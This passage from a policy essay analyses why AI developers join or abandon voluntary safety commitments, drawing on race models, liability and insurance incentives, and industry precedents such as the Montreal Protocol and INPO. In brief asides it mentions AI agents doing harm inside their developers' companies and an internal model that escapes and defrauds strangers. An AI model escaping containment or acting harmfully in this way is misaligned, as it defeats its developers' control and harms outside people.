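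The argument against commitments that depend on rivals starts from the likelihood that at least one rival will refuse to adopt safeguards. Suppose a developer is allowed to abandon its safeguards whenever any of five rivals releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, and each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing such a model in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 41 per cent in the first year and 79 per cent over three years. If the commitment lapses only when two or more rivals release such models in the same year, the chance is 8 per cent in one year and about 22 per cent over three.

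One lapse can cause others. If a careless rival leads developer A to loosen its rules, developer B can cite both of them, and safeguards weaken across the group. OpenAI's policy requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, which would slow this decline but might not stop it. If a rival released a model with safeguards at level 3, a developer could lower its own from level 9 to level 4 and still be more protective.

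Which argument is right depends mainly on how much of their commitment the others can drop when one developer refuses. In the earlier example, adopting costs 5 units and gives 2 to everyone. Suppose E refuses and the other four respond by keeping only part of the standard, with the costs and benefits shrinking in proportion. If E joins instead, it gets 5.

| What the other four do if E refuses | E gets | Each of the four gets |
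|---|---|---|
| Keep the full standard | 8 | 3 |
| Keep 60 per cent of it | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Abandon it | 0 | 0 |

E prefers to join whenever the others would keep less than 62.5 per cent of their safeguards, because 8 × 0.625 = 5. A partial release is therefore enough to make E join. If E refuses anyway, the others still have more than half of their safeguards. The threat is also easier to believe, because each of the four would lose 1.2 units by carrying it out, instead of 3. It is still an odd penalty, because less careful developers also harm the public, and organisers who can punish a holdout some other way should do that first.

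The present clauses don't work like this. OpenAI "may" adjust its requirements by an amount it has not announced, and only if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. These limits protect the public, but they also mean a careless rival loses very little when OpenAI invokes the clause, so it has little reason to become more careful. Google DeepMind's wording is so vague that a rival could not tell whether joining would make any difference. A single holdout would not weaken Anthropic's minimum protections, but Anthropic has not said which rivals would have to sign before it adopted its stricter recommendations.

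A clause that gave rivals a reason to join would need to name them, set out how many must refuse before the commitment changes, and specify which safeguards would remain after that. The developer should not be the only judge of whether a rival has broken the condition, since it gains from deciding that one has. Embedded evaluators could make that judgement if several companies admitted the same team. The clause also has to settle what happens when nobody knows whether a rival is complying. If the commitment continues until someone proves a breach, a secretive rival can exploit it for a while. If it lapses until everyone proves compliance, one developer can suspend it by refusing inspection.

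## What models of AI races say about mutual restraint

A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do is betting that they would rather slow down together than race. The examples so far assumed payoffs that made this true or false. Economists and computer scientists have built models that calculate the payoffs from the value of winning, the speed a developer gains by skipping safety work, and the chance of a disaster. These models are useful for showing which quantities matter most, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Google will do, because nobody has measured most of those quantities. Their results also differ on whether developers should know more about each other's progress.

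### A race with one decision

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

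A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.3. That would give it an almost 30 per cent chance of success, whereas losing would give it a payoff of zero. To be sure of winning, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2, where the follower cannot win even with no safety at all. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4, because the follower then gets a payoff of 0.2 by losing and could get no more by winning. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided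 by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table applies the model to teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous. A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins, and with five teams that happens one time in five. The leading team's advantage also tends to be smaller when there are more teams. The risk is lower when skill matters more than risk-taking. For example, if capabilities range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1, the risk with two fully informed teams and an enmity of 1 falls from 67 to 23 per cent.

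Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know how close their rivals are. A team that sees a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead, and close rivals are common. This does not necessarily count against inspections, because each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot be reassured by seeing a rival slow down and then slow down too.

### How cutting corners spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers copy whatever has worked for others. In the main example, two developers compete for a prize of 10,000, which takes 100 rounds of safe work to reach. They also share an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speed. Safe work costs 1 per round. Unsafe work costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast, but a developer that always works unsafely may suffer a setback and lose everything it has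 earned.

A developer that always works safely averages 51 per round against a safe rival, including its half of the prize. Against an unsafe rival it averages only 0.6, because the rival reaches the prize first. An unsafe developer's results depend on the chance of a setback. The model also includes a chance that someone detects unsafe work. The table leaves this out, and it matters little when the prize is close.

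| Chance of a setback | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 61.6 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 61.0 | 30.8 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 45.7 | 23.1 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 15.2 | 7.7 | Safe |

At 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. At 60 per cent, they face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, because a developer whose rival is safe earns 51 by being safe too and only 45.7 by cutting corners.

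Unsafe work still spreads when the chance of a setback is 70 per cent because a safe developer does so badly against an unsafe one. In this model, safe work spreads only if it does better on average than unsafe work against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe work averages 25.8 against such a rival, whatever the chance of a setback. Unsafe work averages 34.4 when that chance is 70 per cent and 11.5 when it is 90 per cent.

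Two formulas summarise these results when the prize is much larger than the income along the way. If unsafe work is *s* times as fast as safe work, developers are better off all working safely than all working unsafely when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*. Unsafe work spreads when the chance is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, developers would be better off safe but become unsafe when the chance is between 33 and 78 per cent.

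With five developers, this range extends from 33 to 94 per cent. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, and that developer wins the prize. A single holdout can therefore make safety unprofitable for everyone else, even at a level of risk where two developers would both stay safe.

Han and colleagues also model a developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move, much like the "I will match you" promise described earlier. In a short race, this does not reduce the range of conditions in which unsafe work spreads. By the time the matching developer responds, its rival is ahead, and it stays ahead because both then move at the same speed. Matching works better when the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more than the prize.

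The model treats whatever benefits the developers most as best for society. In the main version, a setback harms only the developer that cut corners. In another version, it also harms the rival, which hardly changes the results for a short race. Neither version counts harm to the public, so a race in which unsafe work is "collectively preferred" could still leave everyone else much worse off.

### A commitment that developers may refuse

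If regulators punished all unsafe work, they would also suppress such work where the risk is low and developers gain from speed. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes punishing only developers that promise to work safely and break the promise. In its model, two developers can make this promise to each other before a race. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution slows the cheater down. A developer that refuses to promise is not punished.

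Refusing to commit still has a consequence, because developers who are willing to commit will work unsafely against anyone who refuses. When the chance of a setback is 60 per cent, two committed developers earn 51 each per round, before any cost of making the agreement. A committed developer and a refuser both work unsafely and earn 30.8 each. The refuser can no longer earn 61 by racing against a careful rival, so commitment spreads. When the chance of a setback is 20 per cent, two unsafe developers earn 61.6 each, and refusal spreads.

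The full model has five strategies, including developers that commit and cheat, and developers that commit but leave the punishing to others. When the risk is low, developers that refuse to commit and work unsafely dominate. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers are those that commit, keep their promise and punish cheats. At high risk, developers work safely without any agreement, because caution already benefits them. The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats. But if punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some cheats survive.

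A voluntary commitment can therefore work without a penalty for refusing, provided that the others withdraw their restraint from a refuser. The same threat makes conditional commitments attractive. It is easier to carry out in the model than in reality, because each commitment in the model covers only two developers, so a developer can be safe in its race with one rival and unsafe in its race with another. Anthropic can't train the same AI model carefully for its race with OpenAI and carelessly for its race with Meta. If it relaxed its safeguards in response to one holdout, it would relax them towards everyone. Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

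### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) finished *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the most detailed analysis of pacing so far, twelve days after Amodei proposed slowing frontier AI development. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. The frontier is the capability of the leading firm. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot change.

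There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate of disaster, called the hazard, stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain risky until the threshold catches up.

A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a rate β with each unit of its rival's. In the model, α is larger than β, so both firms' profits rise when they advance together. If α = 2 and β = 1, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profit by about 7.4, and one more unit for its rival divides it by about 2.7. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

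Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed *g*, which keeps them there without risk. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait. Fudenberg and Koh count a profile as an equilibrium only if it is one whatever the firms' current capabilities.

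The two cutoffs come from what a firm loses by slowing from 1 to *g*. If both firms slow down, each firm's profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α because of its own restraint and rises by (1 − *g*)β because of its rival's, for a net loss of (1 − *g*)(α − β). Pacing together is better than racing together if the hazard it avoids is larger than this net loss. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses the full (1 − *g*)α.

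With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table below uses these values and a discount rate of 3. Each entry is a firm's expected future profits divided by its current rate of profit. The last column is for a firm that starts on the threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival, and paces until the rival catches up, when both begin to race.

| Hazard | Both race | Both pace from level positions | Leader slows alone, then both race |
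|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | 0.340 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.322 |

At a hazard of 0.3, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Either firm can guarantee itself 0.435 by racing, so no promise or threat will make it accept the 0.400 it would get from joint pacing. Both firms prefer the race, so this is not a coordination failure. If the hazard stays at 0.3, a disaster is certain eventually, but the profits come early enough to make up for it.

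At 0.9, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and both firms prefer pacing. At 1.2, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

A hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. The model does not specify how many months that takes, so these hazards cannot be read as yearly probabilities. When the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh apply the cutoffs to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable.

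### Why slowing down alone fails in the middle region

A leader in the middle region can fail to start joint pacing by slowing down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is on the safety threshold, 0.1 units ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard is 0.9. When the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time.

If the rival then paces too, the leader ends up with 0.370, compared with 0.345 if it had raced throughout. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to speed up again and gets only 0.340, because it has given up its lead for a short period of safety. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless is therefore right to race as well, although both would do better if they both paced.

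If the two firms are level, it is even less useful for one to slow down alone. The risk depends on the frontier, and the firm that keeps racing moves the frontier just as fast without its rival. The slower firm therefore loses profit without reducing the risk.

The middle region is therefore a version of the stag hunt. Once the firms are pacing, the threat of a permanent race can keep them pacing, since a firm that breaks away would get 0.345 instead of 0.400. The other firm would also benefit from carrying out the threat, because racing is its best response to a rival that races. The threat is therefore more credible than the earlier one to abandon a standard after one developer cheats, which hurt the developers that carried it out.

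Whether two tied firms will pause and wait for safety to catch up depends heavily on how close they start to the safety threshold. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, they will pause only if they are less than about 0.06 units above it. At a constant 1.2, the limit is about 0.09. Beyond that limit, waiting takes too long and the firms keep racing, even though pacing would have been stable if they had begun it earlier. A hazard above both cutoffs is therefore little reassurance to those who think AI is already far ahead of safety research.

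Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because developers sacrifice less by moving at the speed of safety. This lowers both cutoffs. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.3 is then high enough for pacing to be an equilibrium, and a hazard of 0.9 is too high for universal racing to be one. The model leaves out developers' own effect on *g*, although they do much of the safety research themselves.

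### Why hidden models make pacing harder

Outsiders mostly see the AI systems that developers release. In an extension of the model, a firm's new capability stays hidden for a fixed time before it becomes visible, profitable and risky. A firm can therefore race in secret while its rival keeps pacing. By the time the rival finds out, the firm that cheated has a lead equal to the hidden period multiplied by 1 − *g*, and it keeps that lead if both firms then race.

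The table shows what a secret racer gets at a constant hazard of 0.9, with the other values unchanged. Honest pacing gives 0.400.

| Time before the rival finds out | Result for the secret racer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.382 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 |
| 1.0 | 0.410 |

Firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, which is closer to the lower cutoff, they can sustain it only with a delay of up to about 0.09. Secrecy matters only between the two cutoffs. Below the lower cutoff, firms would not pace even with full openness, and at or above the upper one, they can sustain pacing however long the delay.

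Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through embedded evaluators like those Amodei proposed. *Racing to the precipice* seems to imply the opposite, but the teams in its model cannot respond to what they learn. Developers that revise their plans every few months are closer to the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model. Still, an evaluator who tells one firm that its rival is just behind could cause the panic that *Racing to the precipice* describes. Reporting whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit would be safer than publishing everything it can do.

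The extension probably understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes a hidden model cannot cause a disaster until its release. METR's pilot assessment examined how AI agents might do harm while inside their developers' companies. On the other hand, the extension also assumes the rival learns nothing until release, whereas real companies hear rumours and hire each other's staff.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. An agreement between two leading AI powers holds only while each still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Even a slowdown that keeps the leading country ahead shortens the time the trailing country would later need to catch up.

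### When a firm suspects that its rival will never stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model, in which a firm that stops developing can never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither will push the frontier beyond a definite point. At that point, a firm left developing alone would rather stop than continue, and because its rival knows this, the rival can safely stop first.

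With full and immediate information, the argument extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the others will all see it and follow. This is one of the few encouraging results for larger groups, but it assumes that the firms are identical and all know one another to be rational. The argument would fail if one developer cared much less about disaster than the others.

The result is weaker when firms learn of each other's decisions after a delay, because each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

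Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. They study a case in which both firms would stop immediately if each knew that the other would too. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, both firms stop at once in one equilibrium and race until disaster in another. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Mutual restraint can therefore collapse without any real holdout, if each firm thinks the other is probably one.

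Faster detection can even do harm at intermediate levels of trust. It reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof, so a firm that would have stopped at once may wait instead. Both firms stop early again only when detection is fast enough. Better monitoring therefore cannot fully replace trust, at least while detection is still fairly slow.

### Models with more than two developers

Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot represent a coalition facing a holdout, because it has only two firms and one firm pacing alone is not a coalition. With five firms, four might pace while the fifth raced, and the four would have to decide whether their restraint was still worthwhile. The coalition models discussed earlier include that decision but leave out the race itself, in which leads change and danger grows.

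Some newer models allow more developers. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models any number of laboratories and argues that violations are easier to detect when there are few of them. But each deal still requires the partners to set up ways of checking each other, which takes time and money. The newer model most useful for the holdout problem is in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a working paper from November.

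In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but gives safety research less time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe caused by any laboratory destroys every laboratory's future profits. Gan compares the shares laboratories choose separately with a common rule that sets the same share for all of them to maximise their joint profits.

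Gan measures the difference by how much a month's delay must cut the total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough, which equals the monthly discount rate. For three laboratories racing separately, the requirement is 8.3 points. Each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, which raises the requirement to 0.75 points, and the wish to win the prize adds another 7.5. The requirement rises with the number of laboratories, from 5.0 points with two to 10.6 with four.

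Gan then uses the model to estimate what happens when one laboratory slows down alone.

| Laboratories that slow to the common rule's pace | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None of three | 75% |
| One | 57% |
| All three | 6% |

When one laboratory slows down, its two rivals reduce the share of their computing power used for research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The resulting reduction in risk is 27 per cent of what a common rule for all three would achieve.

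Gan's formula gives a rough estimate for the case of two careful laboratories and one holdout, which lies between these results. Each laboratory contributes a third of the total hazard. If the holdout kept its research at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 39 per cent, roughly half of the possible improvement. The chance would be somewhat lower if the holdout slowed down a little, as the two rivals do in the table. A coalition of two would therefore benefit society considerably, but it would not last in this model because each member would gain by speeding up again.

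Gan applies the model to the White House Accord and concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since it sets no limit on speed. If every laboratory raised the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would use some of the added safety to race faster, spending all their remaining computing power on research. If they also had a common limit on speed, the chance would be 4 per cent.

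The percentages depend heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research. If the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent. The laboratories also choose their research share once and cannot change it, so they cannot punish a cheat or reward a rival that slows down. This makes the results rather pessimistic for voluntary agreements, because the model leaves out the threat of renewed racing that sustains pacing between Fudenberg and Koh's two firms.

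## Rewards and penalties that bring developers in

The laboratories in Gan's model would be safer under a common speed limit, but each would gain by breaking it. Governments, customers, insurers and suppliers can change that incentive by rewarding developers that adopt a standard or penalising those that refuse. In the five-developer example, adopting leaves a developer 3 units worse off, so adopting becomes the better choice once the rewards and penalties together are worth more than 3 units.

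A penalty for staying out also weakens a strategic holdout's bargaining position. If four developers have adopted the standard, the fifth gets 8 units by staying out and 5 by joining. A penalty of 4 units reduces its payoff from staying out to 4, so it would rather join. The other four then don't need a participation threshold to bring it in, and without a threshold it has no veto to trade for an exemption.

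Rewards and penalties work less well on other non-participants. A developer that thinks a required test is useless may take the reward and run the test carelessly. One that can't afford to comply needs money or free testing, and a fine would leave it less able to comply. A signatory that already ignores its promises will collect any reward for signing, so organisers should reward only proven adoption.

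### Benefits for members and protection from lawsuits

Firms that never join an industry body still get many of its benefits. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, gives lobbying as an example. To attract members, a reward has to be something organisers can withhold from other firms, such as the information that members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange. But penalising a holdout by withholding safety information leaves its models more dangerous to everyone else. Organisers would do better to reserve commercial benefits for members, such as a faster permit for a new data centre.

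Protection from lawsuits could be worth much more to developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would choose whether to join. While a developer held a certificate, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it in tort, the branch of law that compensates people for wrongful harm. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

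Ball also tries to stop developers from choosing the most lenient private body. If the commission finds that a body has ignored breaches, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified then loses its protection. This gives developers good reason to avoid a body that attracts careless ones.

The value of the protection depends on the lawsuits a developer expects. Suppose that each year a developer has a 10 per cent chance of owing $200 million for misuse of its models and a 1 per cent chance of owing $8 billion. Full protection saves it an average of $100 million a year, so it will join if certification costs $60 million. Ball considers a weaker version that covers only incidents with less than $500 million of property damage. That version would save only $20 million, so the developer would stay out. Ball also suggests the law could merely presume that certified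 developers took reasonable care, but expects some companies might then decline to join.

This reward appeals most to a free rider with substantial assets that American courts can reach. A foreign developer with few assets in the United States has less to gain because it has less to fear from a lawsuit. Ball thinks courts would hold developers of open-weight models liable almost automatically, since a developer can always apply more safeguards to a closed model. These developers would gain a great deal from protection but might struggle to qualify, and Ball suggests separate standards for them.

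One objection is that a certified developer has less reason to prevent misuse that the standard failed to foresee, and that the victims go uncompensated. Ball replies that lawsuits are a poor way to deter misuse or compensate victims. Courts have awarded very different sums for similar harms, and only about half of the money reaches victims. The proposal also leaves developers fully liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as when an internal model escapes and defrauds strangers. Developers have the most control over such failures of containment.

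In November 2026, the American government's AI task force proposed a narrower kind of relief, urging federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report security incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes this as help for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, while Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, presents it as an incentive for AI companies to report. In both accounts, companies qualify by reporting incidents and do not have to sign the White House Accord.

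### Industry custom as evidence of negligence

A holdout may face greater legal risk even without a new law. When courts decide whether a company was negligent, they often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains that a voluntary practice can become the benchmark once experts endorse it and it is common in the industry, even if some companies don't follow it. A developer that skipped a test all its rivals ran would then have to explain why.

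This penalty grows as more developers adopt the standard. If one developer in five runs a test, a holdout can call the test an experiment, but that is much harder when four in five run it. The penalty mainly affects free riders that expect to end up in court. A sincere objector might persuade a judge that its own method is as safe.

Following industry custom can also protect careless members. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company accused of environmental damage could cite its membership of an industry programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. If the programme requires little, every member gets an easy defence, but American courts do not have to accept it. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, an appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings.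 Tug companies did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

### Buyers, insurers and suppliers

A government can refuse to buy from developers that don't adopt a standard. This works only if a developer wants the government's business and the contract is worth more than the standard costs. A contract that brings in $30 million of profit a year will not persuade a developer to adopt a standard that costs it $60 million a year. Governments can also use this power for purposes other than safety. The Pentagon, for example, blacklisted Anthropic even though the company received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

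Insurers can charge more to developers outside a standard, or refuse to cover them. An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has better reason than a trade association to check what a developer does. But an insurer that owes at most $500 million loses the same amount in a $500 million accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has no financial stake in preventing damage beyond that limit. Insurers may also leave a market if they can't price its risks. Ball recounts that in the 1980s, American manufacturers of vaccines and aircraft found insurance unaffordable or unavailable because the courts had made liability so uncertain. A frontier developer in that position might go without insurance unless the law required it.

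Suppliers of chips and cloud computing have the most leverage, because a developer cannot train a frontier model without computing power. A supplier that sold only to adopters could get almost any holdout to adopt the standard if the holdout had nowhere else to buy. But a supplier that does this alone loses sales to those that don't, so suppliers face their own prisoner's dilemma. The law also limits how far they can act together. Several have divided interests as well. Google and Microsoft sell computing power while developing their own models, and Nvidia's Huang lobbied against the proposed industry regulator.

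Governments could impose such conditions on suppliers, as they already do with export controls. Ball warns that chips designed to inspect what their owners compute would contain a security weakness, or even a way for the government to spy on users. He also expects controls to encourage other countries to build their own chip industries, which would remove the leverage. He is more favourable to a proposal to relax federal permitting for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity requirements. That would mostly appeal to developers that are expanding quickly, whose security probably matters most.

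### Why a heavier fine can keep developers out

Organisers may also want to fine members that break the rules. A larger fine makes cheating less attractive, but it can discourage honest developers from joining if inspectors sometimes make mistakes.

Suppose four developers have adopted a standard and members receive extra benefits worth 4 units. The fifth developer gets 8 units by staying out, 9 by joining and complying, and 12 by joining and secretly doing nothing. Inspectors catch a cheat half the time and wrongly fine an honest member one time in ten. With a fine of *F*, the developer gets an average of 9 − 0.1*F* by complying and 12 − 0.5*F* by cheating. Complying is better than cheating when the fine is above 7.5 units, and better than staying out when the fine is below 10. The table shows how this range of fines changes with the quality of inspection.

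| Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of fining an honest member | Fine must be above | Fine must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 75% | 10% | 4.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 6.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 5 |

In the last row no fine works, because any fine large enough to deter cheating also makes an honest developer prefer to stay out. Better detection would allow a smaller fine to deter cheating, and reducing the number of honest developers punished by mistake would let organisers set a larger fine without keeping them out. Precise rules help with both, since an inspector who has to decide whether testing was "appropriate" will sometimes punish an honest developer and excuse a cheat.

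A penalty for staying out also helps. If outsiders face a penalty of 2 units, the fine in the last row can be as high as 15, so any fine between 10 and 15 works. The EU avoids the problem differently, because a developer that refuses to sign the Code can still be fined under the AI Act.

A higher fine may reduce participation without reducing safety. In the first row, a developer that intends to cheat prefers to stay out once the fine exceeds 8 units. Safety doesn't fall when it leaves, because it would not have adopted the standard even if it had signed.

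### The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 penalized non-members, and the penalty grew as more countries joined. Members agreed to cut their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators. From 1990 they also stopped importing these chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped importing products containing them. A non-member could escape the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the bans applied only to non-members that had not adopted the rules.

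Barrett has long argued that trade restrictions of this kind can turn a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Suppose five countries have the same costs and benefits as the five developers, and each country gains 2 units from trading with each of the others. Treaty members trade only with each other, as do outsiders. The table compares each result with free trade and no treaty.

| Other countries that have joined | Country joins | Country stays out |
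|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |

Under the trade ban, a country that joins early loses because it cuts itself off from most of its trading partners. Once three others have joined, it does better by joining too. A participation threshold of four would let countries avoid the early loss. A country that refused to join would give up 5 units and could not block the agreement. Together, the threshold and the trade ban remove both free riding and the veto, which a threshold alone cannot do.

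But the members must be willing to carry out the ban. In the example, each of the four members gets 3 if it keeps trading with the outsider and only 1 if it stops. The Montreal ban was easier to believe because it covered a narrow group of products and because manufacturers in member countries had reason to welcome less competition from outsiders.

By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The trade ban was one of several reasons. In 1990 the protocol's members agreed to set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Substitutes for CFCs also turned out to be affordable, and the American government expected cuts to be worthwhile even if the United States acted alone.

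Frontier AI also has few producers, and most of them depend on chips that cross borders. Governments could restrict chip sales to developers that refused a standard, much as they restricted CFCs. But while customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, no one can tell from a model's answers how carefully its developer tested it. People can also use a foreign model over the internet or download its weights. AI faces the risk shown in the table too, that a ban imposed by too small a group hurts its members and may split the industry into two blocs.

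### Responsible Care without sanctions

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme relied on persuasion. The share of people with a favourable view of the American industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public mostly blamed the whole industry for one company's failures, so the industry's main trade association adopted a common programme in 1989 and required all its members to take part.

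The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own pollution targets and assessed themselves every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so by the time of the study.

King and Lenox tested the results using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much each facility should emit given its size and type of product, and compared its actual emissions with that estimate.

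Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and dirtier for their size and sector. In the simpler statistical models, they also improved more slowly relative to their sector. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between individual firms and facilities, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that test had little data to draw on. The study found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster, and only limited evidence that membership slowed them down.

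Pollution from the whole industry fell by nearly half. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. The programme may have drawn public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

The industry later added outside checks. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by pointing to a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King concludes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have outsiders check compliance.

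Like the chemical companies, AI developers can be hurt by one another's bad publicity, and their standards also tend to prescribe procedures while letting each company set its own targets. The Accord at least requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care did not have in the 1990s. AI has no equivalent of the public emissions record that made this study possible. Researchers can count the safety documents that developers publish, but they can't yet compare how often each developer's models cause harm.

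### Nuclear operators and one another's accidents

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO teams that include staff from other operators regularly inspect each plant and grade its performance. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

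King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had help from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO has twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant to the commission, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. Operators therefore had reason to fix problems while only INPO knew about them. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO achieved by itself.

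The industry's operator-owned mutual insurer adds to this pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Operators can also lose money through another operator's carelessness. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the law requires the operators of all the other reactors to contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor.

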